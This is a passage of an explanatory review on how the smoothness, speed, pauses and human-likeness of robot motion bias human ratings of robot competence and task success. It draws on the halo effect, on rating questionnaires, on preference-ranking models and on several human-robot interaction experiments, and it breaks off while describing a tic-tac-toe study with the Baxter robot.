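# How the look of a robot's motion affects human judgements of whether it did its task

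## What does it mean for motion to bias a judgement of a robot?

Human judgement is one of the standard ways to evaluate a robot. A person watches the robot, live or on video, and then scores it, fills in a questionnaire, or says which of two attempts was better. Researchers in human-robot interaction use these judgements to compare designs. Engineers use them to rank the programs that control robot arms, and sometimes to train those programs with a reward model, a function fitted to people's labels that then scores new behaviour. In each case the person sees how the robot moves as well as what it gets done, so the look of the movement can affect a score that others take to measure only the result.

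Suppose two robot arms each have to pick up a cup and set it down in front of someone. The first moves smoothly, closes its gripper just to the left of the cup, and comes back empty. The second lurches, stops, and jerks sideways, but puts the cup in front of the person. Only the second arm did the task, yet some people might still score the first one higher, and their reasons could differ.

A rater is a person who scores or compares robot behaviour. Task success means that the robot reached its stated goal, by a criterion fixed beforehand. A surface feature is a property of the robot's motion that can change while the task outcome stays the same. The five that matter here are smoothness, speed, human-likeness, legibility and apparent purpose. Smoothness is the absence of abrupt changes in movement, and engineers often measure it by jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. Human-likeness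 is how closely the motion resembles a person's. Legibility is roughly how early and how surely an onlooker can tell the robot's goal from its motion. Apparent purpose is the impression that the robot is pursuing a goal at all.

The criterion for success has to be fixed beforehand because the way a robot moves is sometimes part of its task. Smoothness matters if the robot is carrying a full cup of coffee, since jerky motion can spill it, and speed matters if there is a deadline. Without a criterion, nobody can show that a rater got the outcome wrong. Yet *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to testing from Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, criticises robotics papers for commonly reporting a success rate with little or no information about what counted as success.

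### Misreading, inference and taste

Suppose the video of the gliding arm runs to the end and clearly shows the cup still standing where it started. A rater who says the robot delivered the cup has misread the outcome. The evidence was on the screen, but the graceful approach changed what the rater believed about it. Misreading is always an error, because the rater's answer is wrong under the criterion.

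If the video stops just before the gripper closes, or the arm hides the cup from the camera, raters can't see whether the robot delivered the cup. A rater who guesses that the gliding arm delivered it is making an inference from motion, which is reasonable when the evidence is incomplete. The quality of that inference depends on cue validity, meaning how well the surface feature predicts task success in the set of recordings being judged. If smooth arms in that set deliver nine cups in ten and jerky arms deliver four in ten, the rater was right to guess that the smooth arm succeeded, even though it failed this time. If smoothness is unrelated to success, the rater is using a bad rule.

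Valuing motion involves no false belief. The rater has seen the whole video, knows that the gliding arm missed, and is answering a broader question, such as which arm is better or which would be nicer to have in the kitchen. Preferring the gliding arm may be odd, but a lurching machine near the crockery is unpleasant to live with, and people are entitled to care about that. The preference is a problem if the question was strictly about the cup and the rater answered according to taste, or if somebody later treats the preference as a judgement that the arm succeeded.

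In practice, these explanations can overlap. A rater can see that the arm missed and still infer from its smooth motion that it would succeed on the next attempt. To find out how motion affected a rating, an experimenter therefore has to control what raters can see, ask about success separately from everything else, and compare different motions that end in the same outcome. Answers to "which was better?" alone would be consistent with any of the explanations.

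### The halo effect

Psychologists have found a version of this problem in ratings of people. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, Thorndike (1920) examined ratings of separate qualities by supervisors and others, and found that the ratings correlated too strongly. In one set of ratings of teachers, voice correlated .63 with intelligence, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Thorndike concluded that the general impression of a teacher's ability must have influenced the rating of her voice, and he called this constant error the "halo". The halo effect is the tendency of one good impression to raise ratings of qualities that have little to do with it.

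A correlation is weak evidence of bias, though. Thorndike described such figures as a mixture of the real facts, the halo, and chance errors that lower the correlation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, pointed out that people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average, in which case a rater who links the two is perceiving correctly. The same problem applies to robots. *RoboEval* (2025), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, combines measures of fluency, precision and coordination with measures of progress through a task, and reports that these measures predict success. Raters who give smoother robots higher success scores across a mixed batch of videos may therefore be right.

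Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran an experiment. They filmed two interviews of about seven minutes with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. He was warm and respectful of students in one, and cold and distrustful in the other. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan saw one version. On an eight-point scale, average liking was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. Their reactions to his mannerisms were much the same. About half of the warm group liked his accent, while the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

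He might have smiled more in the warm interview, so the experimenters showed both films without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically. The silent films could not show whether he had softened his accent. The original students were largely unaware that liking or disliking the man had influenced them. Most of those asked denied that it had affected their ratings of his attributes, and the cold group said instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

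Nisbett and Wilson distinguished two forms of the halo effect, which correspond closely to the two kinds of bias in judging robots. In the weak form, people use a general impression to fill in qualities they know nothing about, much as a rater guesses at a hidden outcome. In the strong form, the impression changes their judgement of something they have ample information to assess independently. This resembles misreading a visible outcome, but Nisbett and Wilson's raters judged whether an accent was appealing or irritating, which is a matter of taste, whereas whether a cup has moved is a matter of fact. An earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is closer to the robot case because it concerned a piece of work. Male students rated an essay substantially higher when they believed that an attractive woman had written it, and the effect was very pronounced when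 the essay was poor. Essay quality is still more open to opinion than the position of a cup. The halo effect therefore makes it plausible that graceful motion could cause misreading, but showing that it does would take an experiment with robots and visible outcomes.

### What the questionnaires measure

Few studies of robot motion measure only whether people think the robot did its task, and many don't measure this at all. They measure perceived competence, perceived intelligence, trust, liking, preference or judged success. Only judged success is directly about the outcome, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating the other measures as substitutes for it.

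One of two questionnaires that studies often use is the Godspeed series, which Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) introduced in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*. Raters score a robot on five-point scales between opposite words. The likeability scales include unfriendly/friendly, and the perceived intelligence scales include incompetent/competent and foolish/sensible. In a meta-analysis of studies that used the series, Weiss and Bartneck (2015) counted more than 160 citations by October 2014. They also found contradictory results, across 18 studies of the small humanoid robot NAO, on how a robot's behaviour and its task affect the scores.

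One Godspeed item is a problem for studies of motion because it measures the motion itself. The scale for anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to things, has five items, and one of them runs from "moving rigidly" to "moving elegantly". If a smoother arm raises that item from 2 to 4 and leaves the other four unchanged, the average rises by 0.4 points. A paper could then report that smooth motion made the robot seem more human, when the raters had noticed only that it moved smoothly.

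The other questionnaire, the Robotic Social Attribute Scale or RoSAS, has 18 single words grouped under competence, warmth and discomfort. The competence words are capable, responsive, interactive, reliable, competent and knowledgeable. Its developers documented their work far more fully than Godspeed's did. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue that checks such questionnaires against guidelines for scale development, gave RoSAS 85% (*Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)*, 2024, which lists the checks) and Godspeed 23% (*Godspeed scale*, 2024). *Validation of the Robot Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pan, Croft and Niemeyer, 2017) tried RoSAS on people handing objects to a robot and confirmed that the items within each group measure one thing consistently. However, a scale can be consistent and still measure something other than success.

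People can rate a robot's competence even when it has no task to succeed or fail at. In a small experiment reported in *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge (2020) had 36 people interact with a ball-shaped robot that rolled around a table under three similar control schemes, and then asked which version they would choose to meet again. The robot had no goal beyond exploring, and Scheunemann and colleagues remark that any competence rating would surprise them. People rated its competence anyway, and they tended to choose the version they had rated highest on RoSAS competence or warmth. Godspeed likeability and perceived intelligence showed no reliable link with the choice.

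Liking differs even more from judged success. A rater can believe that the arm missed the cup and still enjoy watching it. Trust is an expectation about what the robot will do under uncertainty, so it can change while the rater's belief about the last attempt stays correct. Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, showed 155 people videos of a robot guessing which of three shells hid an object. The robot guessed right in either three of four rounds or one of four, and its tablet displayed the final score. People trusted the more accurate robot more, which is a sensible response to a known record and doesn't require anyone to have misjudged a round.

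Some items concern the rater's own state. In one test that Bartneck and colleagues report, 16 people watched a robot arm perform two kinds of task at three speeds. The faster it moved, the less relaxed they said they felt (a correlation of −.53). Speed, a surface feature of the motion, did affect this rating, but the rating doesn't measure whether they thought the arm had done its task.

### Choosing between two robots

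Questionnaires are slow, and people use the numbers on them differently, so many evaluations ask for a comparison instead: here are two attempts, which is better? The answer is a preference label. To turn thousands of labels into a ranking, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a score and assumes that the chance of A winning depends only on the difference between the two scores, passed through the logistic function:

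P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As one score's lead over the other grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

Suppose raters give 2 points for delivering the cup and 1 point for gliding. The jerky arm then scores 2 and the gliding arm scores 1, and the formula gives the jerky arm a 73% chance of winning a comparison. If raters cared only about the cup, the difference would be 2 points instead of 1, and the chance would be 88%. Motion has therefore raised the failed arm's share of the votes from 12% to 27%. The gliding arm's point might come from raters who admired the glide or from raters who thought the gripper had the cup, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

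This matters because preferences are increasingly used to measure robot ability. *R2S-Eval* (2026) replaces ranking by success count with a ranking estimated from preferences over recorded behaviour, though these preferences come from a vision-language model (software that interprets images and text) rather than a person. It treats a higher rank as a sign of greater skill at handling objects, which is justified only if the preferences reflect that skill.

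Better designs ask about task progress and preference separately. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions ran two control programs back to back on a real robot arm, without knowing which was which. After each of 612 comparisons, the evaluator scored both programs' progress from 0 to 100, named the preferred one, and explained the choice in writing. The instructions let evaluators decide what to base their preference on. If an evaluator gives both programs 100 for progress and still prefers one, something other than completion decided the preference, and motion is an obvious candidate.

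*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 8,500 preference pairs on simulated robots. For each pair, crowdworkers watched two videos and said which program performed better overall. The paper measures progress separately, by averaging a vision-language model's scores over the last 30% of each video, where completion or failure is easiest to see. It also found that crowdworkers gave more accurate labels when they had to write down their reasons. Given how wrong the Michigan students were about their own reasons, this gain may come from closer attention, and the written reasons deserve some suspicion.

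Jangir and colleagues let raters declare a tie but leave ties out when they fit the ranking. This is defensible, but it means that when two arms achieve the same outcome, only raters with a preference about motion affect the ranking. For example, if both arms deliver the cup, a rater who cares only about the cup will call a tie and be left out, while the ranking will still count a rater who picks the arm with the smoother approach.

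## Do smoothness and speed make a robot look more capable?

Smoothness and speed are the easiest surface features to test, because an experimenter can reprogram how an arm moves without changing its task. Researchers have done this with robots that hand over cups, clear tables, fetch meals and push game pieces. In nearly all of these experiments the robot does its job every time, so a difference in ratings probably comes from the motion. Experiments without failures can show whether motion changes how competent a robot seems, but not whether it keeps people from noticing a failure.

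### Jerk and the minimum-jerk reach

Jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, is what bus passengers feel when the driver suddenly hits the brakes. To score a whole movement, engineers square the jerk at each moment and add it up over the duration T:

S = ∫ (jerk)² dt, from t = 0 to t = T

A low S means a smooth movement. Squaring keeps forward and backward jerks from cancelling out and makes one violent twitch count for more than several mild ones.

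Many different movements can cover the same distance in the same time, with no velocity or acceleration at either end. The one with the lowest S is the minimum-jerk profile. Calvert, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories*, give its general form, which is a fifth-degree polynomial in time. Such a polynomial has six coefficients, and the position, velocity and acceleration at the two ends supply the six conditions that fix them. For a straight reach of length D, the result is

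x(t) = D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), where s = t/T

Here s is the fraction of the time that has passed. Differentiating gives the speed:

v(t) = (30D/T) s²(1 − s)²

This speed curve is a symmetrical hump, with zero speed at both ends and the highest speed in the middle. A reach of 0.5 m in 2 seconds has a mean speed of 0.25 m/s. At the halfway point, where s is ½, the formula gives a peak of about 0.47 m/s, nearly twice the mean. The hand starts very gently, moving only about 5 cm in the first half second.

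The profile matters because it resembles the way people move. Hogan proposed in the early 1980s that human arms minimise jerk, and roboticists have used his model ever since to make robot arms move like human ones. The model implies a straight path, but Calvert and colleagues note that later measurements showed people's hands following a curve when they pass an object to someone.

A simpler program speeds the arm up at a constant rate, holds a steady speed, and then brakes at a constant rate. If the same half-metre reach included half a second of speeding up and half a second of braking, its top speed would be only 0.33 m/s. However, its acceleration would jump instantly from zero to 0.67 m/s², so the jerk at that moment would in theory be infinite. Real motors and heavy limbs make the jump more gradual, which matters in one of the experiments below.

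S also depends heavily on speed, so it is a flawed measure of smoothness alone. If the arm follows the same path, with the same shape of speed curve, in one second instead of two, its velocity doubles, its acceleration quadruples and its jerk is eight times as large. The squared jerk is 64 times as large but lasts half as long, so S is 32 times as large. A researcher who finds that people dislike high-jerk motion may have found only that they dislike fast motion, unless the movements took equally long.

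### Smooth motion against smoother motion

*Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving using Linear or Slow* (Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues, 2020) reports the most lifelike test of smoothness. In a house that the University of Hertfordshire keeps for robot experiments, 38 people each helped a wheeled robot called Fetch clear cups from tables in four rounds. The task was always the same, but the robot's motion varied. In two rounds its speed rose and fell at a constant rate (the linear profile), and in the other two it eased gently into and out of each movement, a film animation technique called slow in, slow out. The experimenters said they were studying how the robot handled object handovers, so that participants wouldn't pay special attention to how it drove.

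None of the five Godspeed scales showed a reliable difference between the linear and gentler motion profiles. On the five-point scale for perceived intelligence, the linear profile averaged 3.57 and the gentler one 3.51. On the single item that runs from incompetent to competent, the averages were 3.84 and 3.78. The gentler profile scored higher on likeability, at 3.71 compared with 3.59, but that difference was also small enough to be chance.

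This null result may hide a real effect. Fetch's navigation software sometimes registered the robot as stuck and made it rotate on the spot. This happened in 17 of the 76 rounds with the gentle profile and 4 of the 76 with the linear one, and many participants mentioned the rotating in their questionnaires. If people liked the gentler driving, the rotating could have cancelled the benefit. The robot's momentum also smoothed out the linear profile, and its turns followed that profile in every round, so participants were comparing a fairly smooth robot with a slightly smoother one.

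Calvert and colleagues found even less of an effect in handovers from a robot arm. The arm handed each of 32 participants a water bottle, a vitamin bottle and a cube along each of four trajectories. The first was the straight minimum-jerk reach. The second gave the vertical and horizontal parts of the movement separate minimum-jerk profiles of different lengths, which curved the path. The third tilted that curve, and the fourth followed an ellipse fitted to recordings of human handovers. Every reach took four seconds, so speed couldn't explain any difference.

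The experiment found no difference in how participants judged the robot's four trajectories. They answered ten questions on seven-point scales about trust, safety, naturalness and how well they and the robot worked together. Their agreement that they trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time ranged only from 6.09 to 6.19 across the trajectories. Only one of the 385 handovers failed, because the participant used the wrong hand, so the outcome barely varied. Many participants said they couldn't tell the trajectories apart, which is the most likely reason for the null result. All four were smooth, and the experiment included no jerky motion for comparison.

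A subtle improvement in smoothness can raise a robot's rating only if people notice it, and whether they do seems to depend also on the machine. In *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover* (2018), two-thirds of one group saw no difference between two ways of moving a humanoid robot. When an industrial arm performed the movements, 93% noticed several differences or strong ones.

People prefer smooth robot motion when the difference is obvious. In *The Influence Of Demographic Variation On The Perception Of Industrial Robot Movements*, Hostettler (2024) showed 930 people pairs of videos of an industrial arm and asked which movement they preferred. One pair compared a smooth movement with a "nervous" one. Most participants in every demographic group preferred the smooth movement, though men's odds of choosing the nervous one were 1.66 times women's, and participants from Europe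 and North America were less likely to choose it than participants from Africa.

This is good evidence about which movements people like, but it is no evidence about how they judge competence, because the arm in the videos wasn't doing a task and participants could judge only how its movement looked. It is also unclear how closely "nervous" corresponds to jerk. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) says that the smoothness setting in earlier work with arms from the same manufacturer controlled the rounding of curves. If the videos used that setting, people may have been reacting to sharp corners in the path as much as to abrupt changes in speed.

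People prefer a smooth arm to a visibly twitchy one, but they don't seem to notice or favor extra smoothness once an arm is reasonably smooth. None of these experiments compared people's ratings of competence for robots that succeeded with jerky motion and robots that succeeded with smooth motion.

### Doubling the speed

In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people think a robot is more capable when it works faster. They used two videos of a robot that rolls into a kitchen, takes a meal out of a microwave and leaves, while a person washes dishes beside it. The slow version took 2.3 minutes and the fast one 1.15, and the robot got the meal in both. Participants watched both videos and, after each, rated on a seven-point scale whether the robot could do each of fourteen chores, such as laundry, taking out the rubbish and looking after a child.

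The slow robot averaged 3.66 and the fast one 4.00. Participants also compared the two robots on each chore, and picked the fast one as more capable 51.8% of the time and the slow one 30.4%. They had noticed the difference in speed. Some said that the faster robot was still too slow, and others that its speed was irrelevant to whether it could do other tasks.

That second comment is sensible, and it shows that this measure is very different from judged success. Nobody asked participants whether the robot had fetched the meal. A person could perceive both videos accurately and correctly conclude that a robot's speed at a microwave is weak evidence of how well it would care for children.

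In a second experiment in the same paper, 186 people rated the robot on the same fourteen chores after watching it either fetch the meal or drop it on the floor. Fetching the meal raised its ratings by 1.27 points. Doubling the speed in the first experiment had raised them by about a quarter as much. The robot also talked in some of the second experiment's videos. Talking does nothing for its physical skill, but it raised the ratings by 0.39 points, slightly more than doubling the speed had.

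These numbers should be read with some caution. Cha and colleagues recruited 20 people for the speed experiment and kept 14. Their statistical test was designed to rule out the slow robot being rated more than 0.3 points lower, yet the averages they report differ by 0.34. The test also has 25 degrees of freedom, which implies 26 paired ratings, but 14 people would give 13 degrees of freedom. The safest reading is that speed probably helped a little, but the experiment was too small to show how much.

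The fast robot also spent less time planning, so it presumably stood still for less of the video. Other experiments suggest that this shorter time standing still could have mattered more than the robot's speed.

### Pauses and changes of pace

In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) varied only the timing of a robot arm's motion. The arm carried a cup from a table to the handover point, always along the same path. None of the motions ended in failure, so the outcome was always the same.

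They began by asking 61 people online to describe the robot in their own words and guess what was in the cup. The robot's motion had twenty timings, which combined two overall speeds, five patterns of speeding up and slowing down, and either a full stop or none. People called the motion smooth, natural, jerky or awkward. They also described the robot as careful, deliberate, hesitant or indecisive, and words for caution and hesitation together formed the largest group. "Careful", "cautious" and "deliberate" were all among the fifteen most common words for slow motion, but none was among the fifteen most common for fast motion.

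Next, 40 new participants saw slow and fast versions of the movement, each with and without a pause, and rated them on seven-point scales. Pausing made the robot seem much less competent. It also made the robot seem less confident and more negative in disposition, and its motion less natural. Moving faster made the robot seem more confident and the cup seem lighter, but hardly changed how competent the robot seemed.

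The paused and unpaused movements took the same total time, so people can't have marked the pausing robot down for finishing late. Their comments suggest they marked it down because a pause made it look as if it was planning or trying to locate something.

Zhou and colleagues turned this idea into a model of the observer. The observer supposes that the robot has an estimate of the situation, with some precision, and that it takes measurements as it moves. Measurements are sharper when the robot is slow and sharpest when it is still. Each possible timing has a cost:

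C = k × duration + 1/(precision at the end)

The constant k sets how much a second of delay matters. The observer expects low-cost timings to be more common, with a probability proportional to e^(−λC), where λ sets the strength of this expectation. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the observed timing how precise the robot probably was at the start. In the model, high starting precision represents confidence.

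An example with invented figures shows why a pause looks bad. A confident robot starts with a precision of 1 and an unsure robot with 0.5. A movement with a pause adds 1 to either robot's precision, while a steady movement of the same length adds only 0.2. Pausing instead of moving steadily lowers the second part of the cost from 1/1.2 to 1/2 for the confident robot, a drop of 0.33, and from 1/0.7 to 1/1.5 for the unsure robot, a drop of 0.76. Because the unsure robot gains more from pausing, an observer who sees a pause has reason to think that the robot was unsure.

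The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings of confidence. A similar model of naturalness, with the sum of squared jerks in place of the precision term, reached 0.90. Both models had adjustable constants and each correlation rests on only eight timings, which inflates the fit somewhat. As a check, the researchers fitted the models to random data and got average correlations of about 0.3. The models haven't yet been tested on new movements, but they give a plausible account of how people rate the robot. On this account, people are making the inference from motion described earlier. They can't see what the robot knows, so they use its timing as evidence.

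Another 40 people compared different patterns of speeding up and slowing down. In the combined data from both experiments, motions with more changes of speed got lower ratings for competence, confidence, disposition and naturalness. The order of the changes also mattered for competence. Starting fast and then slowing down got the highest ratings, reliably higher than going slow, then fast, then slow again. Participants often commented that the robot was slowing down to hand the object over more smoothly.

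This counts slightly against the minimum-jerk profile, which also starts slowly, speeds up and slows down. Yet participants in Calvert and colleagues' study rated minimum-jerk handovers 5.31 out of 7 for natural motion. People probably object to a change of speed that stands out, but accept speed that rises and falls continuously.

### Speeding up near a person

Slowing down doesn't always make a good impression. Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, studied a robot arm designed to share a workspace with factory workers. The arm predicts where a person's hand is going and steers around it. The researchers varied whether the arm sped up or slowed down as it did so, and whether it kept a short or long distance from the person. Each of the 111 participants experienced all four combinations. The researchers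 didn't vary whether the arm succeeded at its task.

Participants rated the robot on four-point scales between opposite adjectives. On the scale from confident (low) to hesitant (high), the accelerating arm averaged about 2.24 and the decelerating arm about 2.54. Acceleration also made the arm seem stronger, more solid and smoother. Distance had no reliable effect on any of these impressions.

The result for confidence is convincing, although a gap of 0.3 is only a tenth of the width of the scale. The result for smoothness is weaker. Its p-value of .037 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if acceleration made no difference. One or two results like that aren't surprising when ten scales are tested and no correction for the number of tests is reported. If the result holds up, it is curious, because it means that people's sense of smoothness is affected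 by whether an arm speeds up or slows down.

Participants also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding an activity feels. Average scores ranged from 2.38 to 2.56, with no reliable effect of speed or distance. The accelerating arm seemed more confident, but it did not make the work feel detectably easier or harder. Neither measure shows whether people thought the arm did its job better.

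### Live robots, videos and playback speed

Most raters see robots on video, where timing may affect them less than it would in the same room. Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025), in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, had a small arm move a piece in Geister, a board game in which players hide whether each of their pieces is good or bad. The arm always pushed the piece one square forward along the same path, so the result on the board was always the same. The researchers compared a slow movement with long stops to six variants, each of which sped up one phase or shortened one stop.

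Ten people watched the arm both live and on video. When watching live, they rated it as more intelligent when it paused for two seconds before lifting the piece than when it paused for a fifth of a second. They also rated it as more lifelike when it withdrew quickly afterwards. Neither difference was reliable on video. Tashiro and colleagues conclude that a robot's physical presence strengthens the effect of timing.

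They may be right, but this experiment can't establish it. Six variants and seven measures make 42 comparisons in each setting. At the usual threshold of p < .05, about two would look reliable by chance, and the researchers found two live and one on video. Several other reported effects reach only p < .1. The same ten people took part in both settings, and if they saw the live arm first, familiarity could also have weakened their reactions to the recordings.

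When people watch a robot on video rather than in person, how its motion looks also depends on the playback speed someone chose. At double speed, the arm on screen moves twice as fast, its jerk is eight times as large, and a two-second pause lasts one second. The motion looks different, although the recorded trajectory and its outcome are the same.

The best evidence that playback speed changes judgements comes from films of people. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) used surveillance footage of a murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in professional football. In four experiments with 1,610 people in total, viewers could see the same action, with the same outcome, as more intentional in slow motion than at regular speed, partly because slow motion made them feel that the person had more time to act.

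Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64* reports that viewers rated how much time the gunman had to assess the situation at an average of 55 out of 100 at regular speed and 69 in slow motion. It also describes a simulation based on the experiment, in which 39 juries in 1,000 unanimously found an intent to kill at regular speed, compared with 150 in slow motion. The difference between juries looks larger because unanimity magnifies small differences. If each jury had twelve members who decided independently, those results would correspond to 76% and 85% of individual jurors finding an intent to kill.

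Reminding viewers how much time had really passed reduced the effect of slow motion but didn't remove it, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*. Showing viewers both speeds also reduced the effect without removing it in four further experiments with 2,737 people, according to the abstract reproduced in MindBlog's *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016). In one murder case, the prosecution had argued that jurors couldn't be biased because they had watched both versions, according to WTTW's *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*.

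Viewers can also get used to an altered speed. In the University of Lincoln's *Carusoa, Burns & Converse (2016)*, vision researchers commenting on the work reported that in their own experiments, viewers' sense of normal speed shifted after about 30 seconds of viewing, with brief repeat viewings later. They advised showing slow-motion clips as briefly as possible and only once. Someone who rates a long batch of robot clips at double speed might adapt in the same way and then find an arm at real speed sluggish.

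It would be a stretch to apply these numbers to robots, because the viewers judged people's intentions and weren't asked about capability. But the mechanism resembles what Zhou's participants did when they called slow arms careful and deliberate. That inference may be sound for a robot that really moves slowly, since it has more time to take measurements and correct its course, whereas slowing down a video gives extra time only to the viewer.

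### Why the speed findings disagree

The results on speed seem to conflict. Faster motion made a robot look slightly more capable in one experiment, and more confident but hardly more competent in another. Hostettler's 930 participants split almost evenly between the slow arm and the fast one. *Measurement instruments*, the Godspeed paper described earlier, includes a test in which people felt less relaxed as an arm sped up. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* cites general findings that low speeds make people feel safer around industrial arms.

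Much of this conflict disappears when competence, confidence, preference and felt safety are treated separately, because one change in speed can raise some of them and lower others. A person can think that a fast arm looks confident, doubt that it is any more competent, and want to stand further away from it. Someone watching on a laptop has no reason to step back, which may be why fast arms are rated higher in some video studies than they would be on a factory floor.

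The experiments also varied speed in different ways. Cha's fast robot moved faster and planned for less time. Zhou's moved faster along a fixed path, with pauses as a separate factor. Lopez's sped up or slowed down only while it avoided a person. In Zhou's experiment, a pause sharply lowered perceived competence even when it didn't make the task longer, so less time spent still may explain part of the small gain in Cha's. Measuring the effect of speed alone therefore requires keeping pauses constant, and shortening a task by cutting pauses should have a larger effect than speed alone would.

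People also seem to consider why a robot changed speed. Zhou's participants said an arm looked considerate when it slowed near someone's waiting hand, but an arm that slows because a person has got in its way looks hesitant, and Lopez's participants rated it accordingly. Similarly, stopping halfway through carrying a cup looks like confusion, though a pause before a move in a game of bluff could look like thought, if the small Geister result is real. Schulz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that fits this pattern, in which participants clicked through still frames of a moving robot at their own pace. They spent the longest on frames in which it was slowing down, presumably because they were working out what it was about to do.

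The starting speed matters as well. Both of Cha's robots were far slower than a person, who can take a meal out of a microwave in well under a minute. Cha and colleagues suggest that people assume any reasonable robot will work at a human pace. If so, going from very slow to slow does little to make a robot look more capable. In the study by Calvert and colleagues, handovers took four seconds, the fastest the arm could manage, while two people need about 1.2 seconds. As Hostettler points out, studies define fast and slow differently, so the fast condition in one study may be slower than the slow condition in another.

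An average near zero can hide disagreement among participants. In Hostettler's study, 57% of men preferred the fast arm and 57% of women preferred the slow one. Among participants aged 30 or under, 54% preferred the fast arm, while 56% of older participants preferred the slow one. These differences are modest, but experiments with a few dozen people rarely have balanced samples. In Zhou's test of speed and pauses, 80% of the participants were men with a median age of 29, while 70% of Lopez's participants were women. If impressions of competence even loosely follow preference, some of the disagreement between studies will come from differences in who took part.

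## Does human-like or lifelike motion raise ratings?

A robot arm can move smoothly without moving anything like a person. Many designers try to make robots move like people or animals, hoping that people will like and trust them more. The results are harder to compare than those on speed, because researchers use "human-like" and "lifelike" for several different changes to a robot's motion.

### What researchers mean by human-like

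The most literal way to make a robot's motion human-like is to record a person and have the robot reproduce the movement. A looser method keeps the robot's own path and copies only the timing of human movement. The minimum-jerk profile and the two-thirds power law can both supply that timing. The power law describes how people slow down on tight curves when they draw. In one common form of the law, the hand's speed is proportional to the cube root of the curve's radius, so the hand moves half as fast around a bend with an eighth of the radius.

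Other designers add gestures the task doesn't strictly need, such as a glance at an object before reaching for it. Many come from film animation. Animators have a character draw back an arm before throwing, which they call anticipation, and they move limbs in arcs because straight lines look stiff. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (Schulz, Torresen and Herstad, 2019) reviewed 27 articles on robots that moved in such ways and concluded that the techniques improve how people perceive robots and how well they understand them. But the review deliberately included pilot studies and informal evaluations, and Schulz's later test of one technique on the Fetch robot found no reliable benefit.

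Copying a person's movements onto a robot doesn't guarantee that they will look human. In *ECHO-G* (2026), 45 people watched a simulated humanoid gesture along with speech and rated the gestures on five-point scales. Human movements transferred to the robot's body averaged 2.67 for human-likeness, while gestures that a program generated from the speech and its text averaged 3.45. A humanoid's joints and proportions differ from a person's, so the transfer may have distorted the original movement. The team that ran the comparison also built the winning program, so the result calls for some caution.

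Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026), in *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, copied human movement less directly. They had 22 people trace all the capital and small letters of the alphabet on a touchscreen, and kept 3,142 of the tracings. For each stroke of each letter, their program then blended the tracings into one movement:

p(t) = Σ wₖ(t) × [mₖ + gₖ(t − tₖ)], summed over k = 1 to 20

Here p(t) is the state of the pen at time t, including its position and how hard it presses. The program divides the stroke into 20 overlapping pieces. Piece k is centred on time tₖ, mₖ is the average state of the pen in that piece, and gₖ is how quickly the state was changing. The weights wₖ(t) add up to 1 and are largest for the pieces nearest to t. The resulting stroke is a compromise between many people's strokes, and its pressure is more even than that of real writers.

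A separate group of 21 people watched a simulated arm write the letters and rated each one on a scale from 0 (like the original font) to 100 (like human writing). The average was 71.5, and 81% of the ratings were above the midpoint. Averages ranged from 57 for a capital F to 84 for a lowercase o, and individual raters' averages ranged from 50 to 96.

These ratings cover both the motion and the result, because Kenan and colleagues told participants to judge the movement and the finished letter together. A wobbly, hand-drawn-looking F could therefore get a high score however the arm moved. They also had no comparison group that watched an arm trace the font itself, so nobody knows how much of the 71.5 came from the human demonstrations.

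Afterwards, participants rated how much each factor had influenced them on a five-point scale. Position scored highest (3.71), followed by the order of the strokes (3.57), force (3.52) and speed (2.81). These ratings are self-reported, so they may not match what influenced participants. Speed may have come last because a font has no speed, so speed is little help in judging whether a letter looks more like a font or like handwriting. Participants also gave their opinions of human-like robot behaviour in general. They agreed most that they preferred it (3.76) and least that it affected trust (3.24).

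### Tic-tac-toe against one arm or a whole robot

In *Effects of form and motion on judgments of social robots' animacy*, Castro-González, Admoni and Scassellati (2016) varied both how a robot moved and how much of its body was visible in the same experiment. Participants stood across a table from Baxter, an industrial robot with two arms and a head, and played at least ten games of tic-tac-toe against it. Some saw the whole robot, while others saw only its left arm because a curtain hid the rest.

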